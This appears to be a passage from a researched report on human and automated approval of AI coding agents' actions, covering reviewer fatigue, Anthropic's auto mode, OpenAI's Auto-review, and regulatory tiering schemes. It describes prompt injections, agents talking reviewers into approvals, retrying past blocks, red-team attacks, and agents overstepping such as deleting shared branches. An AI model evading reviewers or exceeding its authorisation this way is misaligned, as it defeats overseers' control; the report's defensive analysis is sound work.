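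Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session stopped it about 17% of the time. Among those who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% did. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. If fatigue is the cause, reviewers lose attention long before the end of a working day, because 50 requests at 30 seconds each take only 25 minutes.

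The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A programmer on a real project might read more carefully, or might be too absorbed in the work to read at all. Anthropic was also studying its own product and published the results to explain why it was making automated review the default.

People do much better when they expect trouble. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. Over 40,000 plays, the average player caught two threats in three. About 34% of the commands were threats, far more than in real work, and players knew they were being tested. Some also caught threats by refusing almost everything. Players caught every threat in 35% of plays, but they did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe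 commands in only 21% of plays. The game and the experiment used different commands and different people, so expectation may not explain the whole gap. Still, the game suggests that many people can recognise a dangerous command if they are looking for one.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but this alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, which is more revealing. A plan describes the agent's proposed actions in ordinary language, and it arrives when the user is already thinking about the task. Users may reject a plan because they want a different design, though, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger.

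By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both.

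Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to those with automated review. The sessions were from May and June 2026, had been flagged for review by Anthropic's safety systems, and came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the 0-to-10 severity scale. Harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. Manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

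This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because sessions weren't randomly assigned to each kind of review. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow that advice put their riskiest work in the manual group, which would raise its rate of serious harm even if both kinds of review worked equally well. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall.

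People who read an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who had not (70% compared with 43%). Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, but they give a deployer little reason to expect that a warning or a training session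 about the dangers will make people read more closely.

People's review of finished code shows a similar drift over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

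The agents may have improved, in which case approving more of their code was reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality. They think declining attention is a better explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on.

### A model in which more review is less safe

If attention falls with each request, escalating more actions can let more harm through. Turan simulates a reviewer who catches everything for the first *C* requests and then gets worse. After ℓ requests, the probability of catching a dangerous action is

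r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With *C* = 25, the reviewer's catch rate is 100% through the 25th request. It then drops by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this curve to the same 125 coding-agent actions he had scored for risk, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or blocking. The fewest dangerous actions get through when the system escalates an intermediate number of actions. If it escalates few, dangerous ones go ahead without review, and if it escalates nearly all, a tired reviewer approves dangerous ones.

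| Requests before attention declines (*C*) | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The reviewer's stamina matters more here than the choice of threshold. With a capacity of 50, even escalating every action lets through 39% of the dangerous ones, slightly less than the lowest share achievable with a capacity of 25.

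The peak in safety follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than measured. The idea of such a curve comes from *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also evaluated its method on simulated people. Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a break, whereas Anthropic's testers caught about 17% at their freshest. The actions are also deliberately hard cases. A deployer shouldn't copy the 64%, but the simulation does identify a factor that the cost rule leaves out, which is reviewer fatigue.

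That cost arises because one request can leave the reviewer less attentive to the next. Suppose the retailer's reviewer is on the declining part of the curve, and 20 more refunds are waiting, each with an expected loss of $8. One unnecessary request lowers the chance of catching an error by two percentage points for each of the 20, which costs 20 × 0.02 × $8 = $3.20. The request also takes $2 of the reviewer's time, so its total cost is $5.20. If attention falls this fast, the retailer should escalate fewer refunds than the cost rule suggests.

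Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as dangerous. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who was strict about compliance. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The personas were instructed to have different attitudes to risk, so real colleagues might agree more or less. If two reviewers on a rota differ as much as the cautious and pragmatic personas did, an agent's permissions will depend on who is on duty. Paying closer attention would not fix this, but written examples of what to refuse would help.

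### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have studied this problem for decades. Prescribing software may warn a doctor that a new drug interacts with another the patient takes, and the doctor can accept or override the warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and put the override rate for these warnings at 79.8%. An earlier analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), put it at 90%.

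A doctor can be right to override an alert, because it may be a duplicate or there may be a good reason to go ahead (*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, 2026). In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies in which pharmacists or doctors checked overrides afterwards and judged between 29.4% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. Doctors at some hospitals were therefore mostly ignoring bad alerts, while those at others were also ignoring good ones.

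Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied the records of 112 primary care clinicians in New York to find out why clinicians ignore alerts. The clinicians' software issued drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over the following months.

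The study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't prove that extra reminders caused the lower acceptance. But the pattern doesn't match Turan's curve, in which every request tires the reviewer. It suggests that crowding reminders together and repeating them do more harm than the total number of reminders. If the same holds for agents, ten requests during one task would be worse than ten spread over a day, and asking again for the same permission would be worse than asking for a new one.

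### Whether overseeing wears people out

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" in a way that goes deeper than fatigue. To judge an agent's action, an overseer has to know the work, follow what the agent has done so far and notice when something is off. People keep these abilities through practice, and agents take over the work that provides it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, since the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. The paper adds that the agent can get worse too, because a developer who treats careless approvals as a sign of success will train the next version on them.

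One objection is that people will adapt to overseeing agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine user only has to judge a result, while someone overseeing an agent must authorise actions and keep track of an unfolding plan. Another objection is that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these are necessary, but say that people rarely read explanations in detail and that no screen design can prevent exhaustion after a long session.

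The short-term part of their argument has reasonable support, including the drop among Anthropic's testers. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker, because much of it comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, or from developers' descriptions of their own experience. Ancker and colleagues also found that responses to new reminders held up for months, which counts against a steady decline, although accepting a reminder takes much less skill than judging an agent's plan.

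Mitchell and colleagues would keep human oversight and have developers save people's attention for decisions that need judgment. Developers would also group related actions so that a reviewer can assess them together, and have software check whatever it can beforehand. At critical moments, the reviewer might have to record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers would rotate reviewers, enforce breaks and avoid giving the job to anyone who benefits from a quick approval.

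### Fewer requests and better ones

Part of that programme is now a common reply to the critique. In a short post, *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance, recommends fewer approval requests, a short list of actions that no system approves automatically, and a second check by a different system. Sending people fewer requests is meant to get them to read each one properly.

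*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes a Baltimore hospital that began showing doctors only the severe drug interaction warnings. The share of drug orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, but the share of alerts that doctors accepted rose only from 5.3% to 7.4%. Doctors accepted warnings about duplicate prescriptions exactly as often as before, and warnings about allergies slightly less often. The small overall gain may not reflect better attention, because doctors may always have accepted more of the severe interaction warnings. The hospital couldn't check this because it couldn't separate severe from intermediate warnings in its earlier records.

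*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (2025) describes another hospital, where 55% of physicians admitted dismissing alerts unread. Removing about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month didn't significantly change what they prescribed. The hospital seems to have lost little by dropping those alerts, which is a good reason to drop them. But the result doesn't show that physicians read the remaining alerts more carefully.

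The figures from Anthropic's testers also suggest that reviewers with a lighter load would still miss most harmful actions. Suppose a deployer cuts a reviewer's load from 100 requests to 20, and ten of the remaining requests are for harmful actions. If the catch rate rises from 5% to 17%, the reviewer stops an average of 1.7 harmful actions instead of 0.5, and more than eight still get through.

Making each request more informative looks more promising. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a comparison of two hospitals with the same kind of drug interaction warnings. Clinicians accepted all of the most severe warnings at the hospital whose software displayed them in tiers by severity, compared with 34% at the other. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the rate of exactly 100% may mean that clinicians at the first were unable to override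 those warnings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the agent's line-by-line changes were less likely to approve several of the riskiest types of action without scrutiny, such as reading passwords or changing live systems. General carefulness may not explain this, because developers who reviewed code carefully in general didn't show the same pattern. Wu and colleagues suggest that a list of changes gives the developer something concrete to check.

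About 65% of the same developers wanted an agent to stop and ask before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when their instructions were ambiguous. A deployer could start with those two cases and present each request the way Claude Code presents a plan, with the purpose and the likely effects in plain language.

Overseers learn what an agent normally does by reading its routine requests. A threshold that removes those requests leaves them with only the hard cases, a drawback that follows from Bainbridge's irony. Neely therefore sees value in reading everything early in a deployment. A deployer can start with a low threshold and raise it once staff know the agent well. After that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI, which uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

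## Tiered approval in use and proposed

Anthropic and OpenAI have put an automated reviewer between their coding agents and the user because people pay less attention as they receive more approval requests. In both systems, fixed rules let most actions proceed and the reviewer decides on the rest. The user usually hears about an action only if the reviewer blocks it and the agent can't find another way. Singapore's regulator, Amazon's cloud business and academic researchers have proposed other arrangements, several of which require more human involvement.

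### Auto mode in Claude Code

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent use a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, without review. The agent can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because the user can inspect those edits later. All other actions go to an automated reviewer before they run, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the computer.

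Auto mode still applies users' narrow standing permissions, such as one that allows a particular code formatter, but ignores those as broad as a blanket approval of "python" commands.

The reviewer has two stages. The first gives only a one-word answer and is instructed to block an action if in doubt. The second reasons step by step about the actions the first blocked, so most actions skip this slower and more expensive stage.

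Anthropic gives the reviewer more than twenty rules for blocking actions such as leaking data, switching off logs or changing software that other people depend on. A few exceptions allow routine steps, such as installing packages that the project already lists. The reviewer must judge an action by what it would do, even if the command looks harmless. For example, if the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the reviewer must evaluate the program.

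Auto mode must also check whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. At Anthropic, a user once asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on a shared server and tried to delete every one that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this deletion, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

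The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by stating that the user had already agreed. It removed the output because web pages and files can contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack an agent. This leaves the reviewer with less information. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

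In Anthropic's tests of the alternatives, a reviewer that also saw the explanations and output did worse on cases where an agent had overstepped. A reviewer that saw only the commands missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and, as in Codex, an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

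False alarms alone can reach the limit of twenty. At Anthropic's measured rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 5,000 harmless actions in one session will trigger about 20. Retrying also gives an agent more chances to get past the reviewer. If each of three attempts at the same harmful result independently had a 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the reviewer is likely to judge similar attempts the same way.

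### What auto mode's error rates measure

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 actions that Claude Code took for Anthropic's own staff. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, all of them either refused by an employee or flagged afterwards. The reviewer let through about nine of them, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to catch too.

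In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of each change outweighed its benefits.

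Anthropic considered auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably worse for those who carefully approve every action. Few people may be that careful, since paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

Anthropic later worked with Apollo Research for two weeks to find the reviewer's weaknesses. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic used these to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer, including on attacks Anthropic had not received. On those unshared attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss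 rate fell from 12% to 7%.

Auto mode's miss rates of 17% and 7% are for different kinds of behavior, so they don't show that the reviewer improved. The 17% is for agents that were trying to help and went too far, where it is often hard to decide what the user agreed to. The 7% is for attacks that Apollo designed to be malicious, and a user's vague request is unlikely to seem like permission to send passwords to a stranger. The first version of the reviewer also did better on invented attacks, missing only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The difference between that figure and the later 7% doesn't show that the reviewer got worse, either.

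The 7% also covers the attacks that Anthropic used to make its improvements. A fair comparison would run both versions on the same real cases, ideally many more than 52. It would also report false alarms, because a reviewer can always lower its miss rate by blocking more.

### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI uses the sandbox boundary as the approval threshold for Codex. Auto-review keeps that boundary but sends Codex's requests to act outside it to a separate agent instead of the user.

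Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives the agent's visible messages and the output of its tools. It doesn't receive the agent's private reasoning, but it can run read-only checks of its own. It may therefore be able to confirm that job 123 belongs to the user. But the content of a hostile web page that the agent has read can also reach the reviewer.

A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer takes this approval into account but can refuse again if company policy doesn't let users authorise that kind of action.

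How much the reviewer has to do depends on where the company draws the boundary. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff's agents run certain harmless commands, such as listing proposed code changes, outside the sandbox without approval. The agents can reach approved websites, can't reach certain others, and must ask about unfamiliar ones. Administrators set these requirements, and staff can't override them. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends in its documentation making a narrow change to the boundary, such as allowing one more folder, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them.

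In a sample from March 2026, Trębacz and colleagues found that Auto-review approved 99.1% of user-approved requests to leave the sandbox. Its false alarm rate would be 0.9% if the users were always right, but they probably weren't, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

OpenAI measured misses mostly on invented cases because its real traffic contained too few dangerous ones. The table shows the published results for both reviewers.

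| Reviewer | Test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first version | 52 real actions that overstepped | 17% |
| Auto mode, first version | 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, after improvements | Apollo's synthetic attacks | 7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that overstepped | 9.7% |
| Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections, three categories | 0.7% |
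| Auto-review | The same, with all categories | 9.8% |
| Auto-review | Whole sessions from a test called MonitoringBench | 3.9% |

The 0.7% covers attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding other categories, such as destructive deletions, raises it to 9.8%. OpenAI says the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that its researchers often agreed with it. If so, the disagreement is partly about what counts as harmful.

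The MonitoringBench result is hard to compare with the others because OpenAI counted a session as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it. A reviewer that refused 1% of actions at random would, by that measure, catch 39% of sessions with 50 reviewed actions.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. In tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The researchers also don't regard it as protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check.

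### The two systems compared

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing group, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Anthropic's and OpenAI's products as of July 2026. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.8% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Without Auto-review, 19% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, and Auto-review stopped about 70% of those. The test also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

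Both companies have since extended their systems. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team plans in August, and on 22 October it announced that most Claude apps would follow within a week. OpenAI now also uses Auto-review for persistent agents, which keep running between tasks. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026), by October OpenAI had made Auto-review mandatory for internal use of Codex and revised it to block attempts to disable monitoring. Meta has a similar system for approving low-risk code changes, described in InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

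### Singapore's four checkpoints

Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework relies more on people. IMDA recommends that a person approve four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision about someone's health care
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment
- unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
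- actions the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Sending even a trivial e-mail is irreversible, so an agent that answers 500 customer e-mails a day would need 500 approvals if every irreversible action required one. IMDA itself warns that constant approval requests lead to alert fatigue.

The checkpoint for unusual actions can catch harm that nobody thought to list. But it requires a record of what is normal, which a new agent doesn't have, and it can produce many false alarms. If roadworks force 3% of 1,000 daily deliveries onto very long routes, someone has to approve 30 harmless detours a day.

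The companies in IMDA's case studies set their own approval thresholds. Tencent's coding agent, for example, can read files without asking. A user's approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the agent has to ask again.

The company Dayos scored each type of IT ticket on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent resolves most tickets alone. For about 30%, the agent finds the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

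Dayos's tiers also show how easily categories overlap. The agent handles "access requests" alone but is never supposed to handle "permission modifications", even though granting someone access normally modifies their permissions. A deployer can find such overlaps by giving two colleagues the same 50 past tickets to sort and checking where they disagree.

When the approval system fails, for example because no reviewer is reachable, IMDA recommends blocking the action. Blocking is usually safe, but not when delay causes harm, so a deployer should list in advance any emergency actions the agent can take alone.

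### Autonomy that an agent earns

An international group of researchers, developers and officials that met in Singapore in May 2026 proposed requiring more human approval at first and letting the deployer relax the requirements as the agent proves reliable. Similarly, European payment providers have to keep fraud low to skip checks on larger payments.

Earned autonomy works best for actions that are frequent and easy to check. An agent needs about 300 actions without an error to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%. An agent that resolves 60 tickets a day could do this in a week. One that updates a live system once a week would need almost six years, and its developer would probably have replaced the underlying model several times by then. In practice, humans must either keep approving rare, high-stakes actions indefinitely or decide whether to grant autonomy based on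 something other than the agent's record.

The record must also include mistakes that reviewers prevented. If an engineer refuses five of an agent's 300 proposals and the other 295 go well, the deployer should count five errors. If reviewers approve almost anything, a lack of refusals doesn't show that the proposals were sound, so someone has to check the results separately.

### Autonomy levels and certificates

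*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents into five levels by the user's role. It illustrates the levels with an agent that researches how generative AI has affected the American economy.

| Level | User's role | How the research gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent share the work, and the user can take over any part |
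| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or needs approval for an important action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off |

They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run freely on a simple task. IMDA cites these levels in its account of human involvement, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts all five, with stricter controls at higher levels.

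An escalation threshold matters most at level 4, where the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. The level doesn't determine where the threshold should be. One level 4 agent could ask for approval of every payment, and another only for payments above $10,000.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. A developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, along with evidence that it stays at or below the claimed level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing a certificate. A developer that later gave the agent a new tool, such as one for changing a database, would have to renew the certificate.

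The proposed test starts with the agent working alone. If it fails to reach a set success rate, a user gives it approvals and refusals, then advice, and so on until it reaches that rate. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed.

This test doesn't measure what a certificate is supposed to guarantee. An agent that often fails alone but succeeds with a user's approvals would be rated level 4, even if it doesn't reliably ask before deleting files. The rating therefore depends partly on capability, although it was meant to be independent of it. A more direct test would give the agent tasks that include actions requiring approval and count how often it takes those actions without asking.

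Feng, McDonald and Zhang leave open how to prevent careless approvals at level 4. They also worry that an agent with its own goals could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. This concern also applies to earned autonomy.

### Amazon's tiers

In *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, advises customers to sort an agent's actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent takes low-risk, reversible actions autonomously, notifies an operator when it takes medium-risk actions, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. Software first filters out anything that violates company policy, so reviewers receive only the doubtful cases. If no reviewer answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default.

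The notification tier is useful when an operator can still reverse the action after reading the message. An agent that gives a contractor access to a folder could notify the folder's owner, who can withdraw the access within minutes. But an owner who receives 200 such messages a day will probably stop reading them, just as reviewers stop reading approval requests.

Another page of the same guidance, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, is stricter. It lets an agent read data freely but requires one reviewer's approval for even a low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, possibly from several people. An agent correcting a typo in an internal document would need a reviewer's approval under this page but not under the first.

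The stricter page also requires that fixed rules determine an action's final tier. AWS reasons that if a language model assigns the tier and has read the same hostile web page as the agent, the text on that page could cause it to label a dangerous action low-risk. A fixed rule such as "every payment needs approval" applies whatever the web page contains.

Anthropic's reviewer is less exposed to this problem than OpenAI's because it doesn't receive tool output. Both systems use fixed rules to decide which actions need review. A language model then approves or blocks those actions, whereas in the stricter AWS page's approach a person does. A deployer that wants both human and model review could use fixed rules to send a short list of actions to a person and everything else that needs review to a model.

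### Spending limits

Money is a natural measure of harm for agents that buy things. Technology companies are developing shared protocols for such purchases, and IMDA lists OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol and Alipay's Agentic Mobile Protocol. IMDA recommends using a standard protocol when an agent handles a financial transaction. The deployer still has to choose a spending limit and decide what happens when the agent reaches it.

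An agent can ask for approval above the limit, as in IMDA's example of a user who wants to approve larger purchases, or a system can block larger payments entirely. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, takes the second approach with an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use and caps its total transfers at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it.

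Suppose base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%. The agent can't transfer more than $525,000, even if someone plants an instruction to send more. This limit doesn't depend on a reviewer's alertness or a model's judgment. But it doesn't ensure that the right people get the money. The agent could still overpay one employee by $25,000, so the company also needs a limit for each person.

A hard ceiling suits a payroll because the company knows roughly what it will pay. For an agent that buys supplies at changing prices, an approval limit combined with a higher hard ceiling would cause fewer interruptions while still capping the loss.

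### Five actions under each scheme

The table applies the published rules to five actions, assuming default settings and an agent with the necessary tools. "Reviewer" means an automated reviewer and "person" means human approval.

| Action | Auto mode | Auto-review | Singapore's checkpoints | AWS, three tiers | AWS, stricter page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file of passwords | Proceeds | Proceeds | Person, if outside the agent's task | Unclear | Proceeds |
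| Run a script that overwrites data in the project folder | Reviewer | Proceeds | Person, if the data are sensitive or unrecoverable | Proceeds, if low-risk and recoverable | Person |
| Delete old branches from a shared server | Reviewer | Reviewer | Person | Person | Person, stricter approval |
| E-mail a customer | Reviewer | Reviewer | Person | Person | Person, stricter approval |
| Pay a $30 invoice | Reviewer | Reviewer | Person | Person, unless recoverable | Person, stricter approval |

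The autonomy levels don't sort individual actions. A level 5 agent would take all five actions without asking, a level 1 agent would wait for the user's instructions, and a level 4 agent would ask about whichever ones its user had listed. With earned autonomy, a person might approve each action at first. E-mails and small invoices would probably be the first to go ahead without approval, because the agent handles many of them and staff can check the results. Spending limits affect only the invoice.

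None of the schemes that sort actions lets the agent delete shared branches unchecked, but they differ on who should check. An automated reviewer is likely to be more consistent, while a person may know that a colleague still needs one of the branches. The deletion is rare and hard to undo, so it is a good candidate for review by both.

The password file shows that reading isn't always safe. Reading it changes nothing, but if the agent then sends the passwords to an outsider, nobody can make them secret again. Auto mode and Auto-review depend on catching the agent when it tries to send them. A deployer can remove the risk more reliably by keeping the file where the agent can't open it.

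The two coding systems differ mainly in what they review. Auto mode reviews the script because it is a command, while Auto-review does not because the script stays inside the sandbox. The sandbox protects other systems from the agent, but not the user's own work in the project folder, so anyone who relies on it should keep a backup that the agent can't change.

The cost rule supports a spending limit for the invoice. In the earlier refund example, a $2 review was worth its cost only above $250. If invoices go wrong as often as those refunds, having a person review a $30 invoice costs far more than it saves. The agent also needs a limit on its total spending so that it can't pay the same $30 a thousand times.

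## Letting the agent judge when to ask

A deployer can also let the agent decide when to ask a human, relying on its training and instructions to make it stop when an action looks risky or a request is unclear. Sandboxes, automated reviewers and payment caps instead stop actions from outside the agent.

The agent often has information that a fixed rule lacks. A rule that escalates every deletion will stop an agent from removing a folder it copied a minute ago, even though the agent can work out that the deletion is harmless. The agent may also notice a danger that no rule covers. The weakness is that the same model chooses the action and judges whether it needs approval. If the model reads "clean up old branches" as covering a shared server, it has no reason to ask, because on its reading the user has already agreed.

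### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026, is a public document about how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI trains the models to follow it. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

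Each principle in the Model Spec has a level of authority. No instruction can override a root-level principle. A user-level principle is a default that the user or the product's developer can override with an explicit instruction.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a principle that the model should limit the side effects of its actions and inform the user about them. In October, OpenAI moved this principle from root level to user level. According to the Japanese online newspaper 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026), the new text requires explicit, specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request implies or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regrets the demotion but notes that it may change little in practice, given what users could already authorise.

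OpenAI also added a root-level principle on human oversight. A model must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, pause or shut it down, and must not hide relevant information from them. Unless told otherwise, it must treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if the task looks like a test.

A user can therefore tell an agent to stop asking about deletions, but can't tell it to resist being switched off. A company that wants its agents to ask before every deletion shouldn't rely on the default, because any employee could waive it. It can instead put this requirement in the developer's instructions, which outrank the user's, or enforce it in software.

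KIberblick, a German site for IT professionals, describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the supplier's bank details have changed. A limit on the amount would miss this change if a fraudster sent a small invoice. But a deployer could easily write this case as a fixed rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be a new supplier whose invoice is plausible but slightly higher than the quote.

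The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), described how a user and an agent could agree on limits before the work starts. This "scope of autonomy" specified which goals the agent could pursue, which side effects were acceptable and when it had to pause. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The agent replies with a single list of what it will book, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for confirmation. Once the user confirms, it can make all the reservations without further questions.

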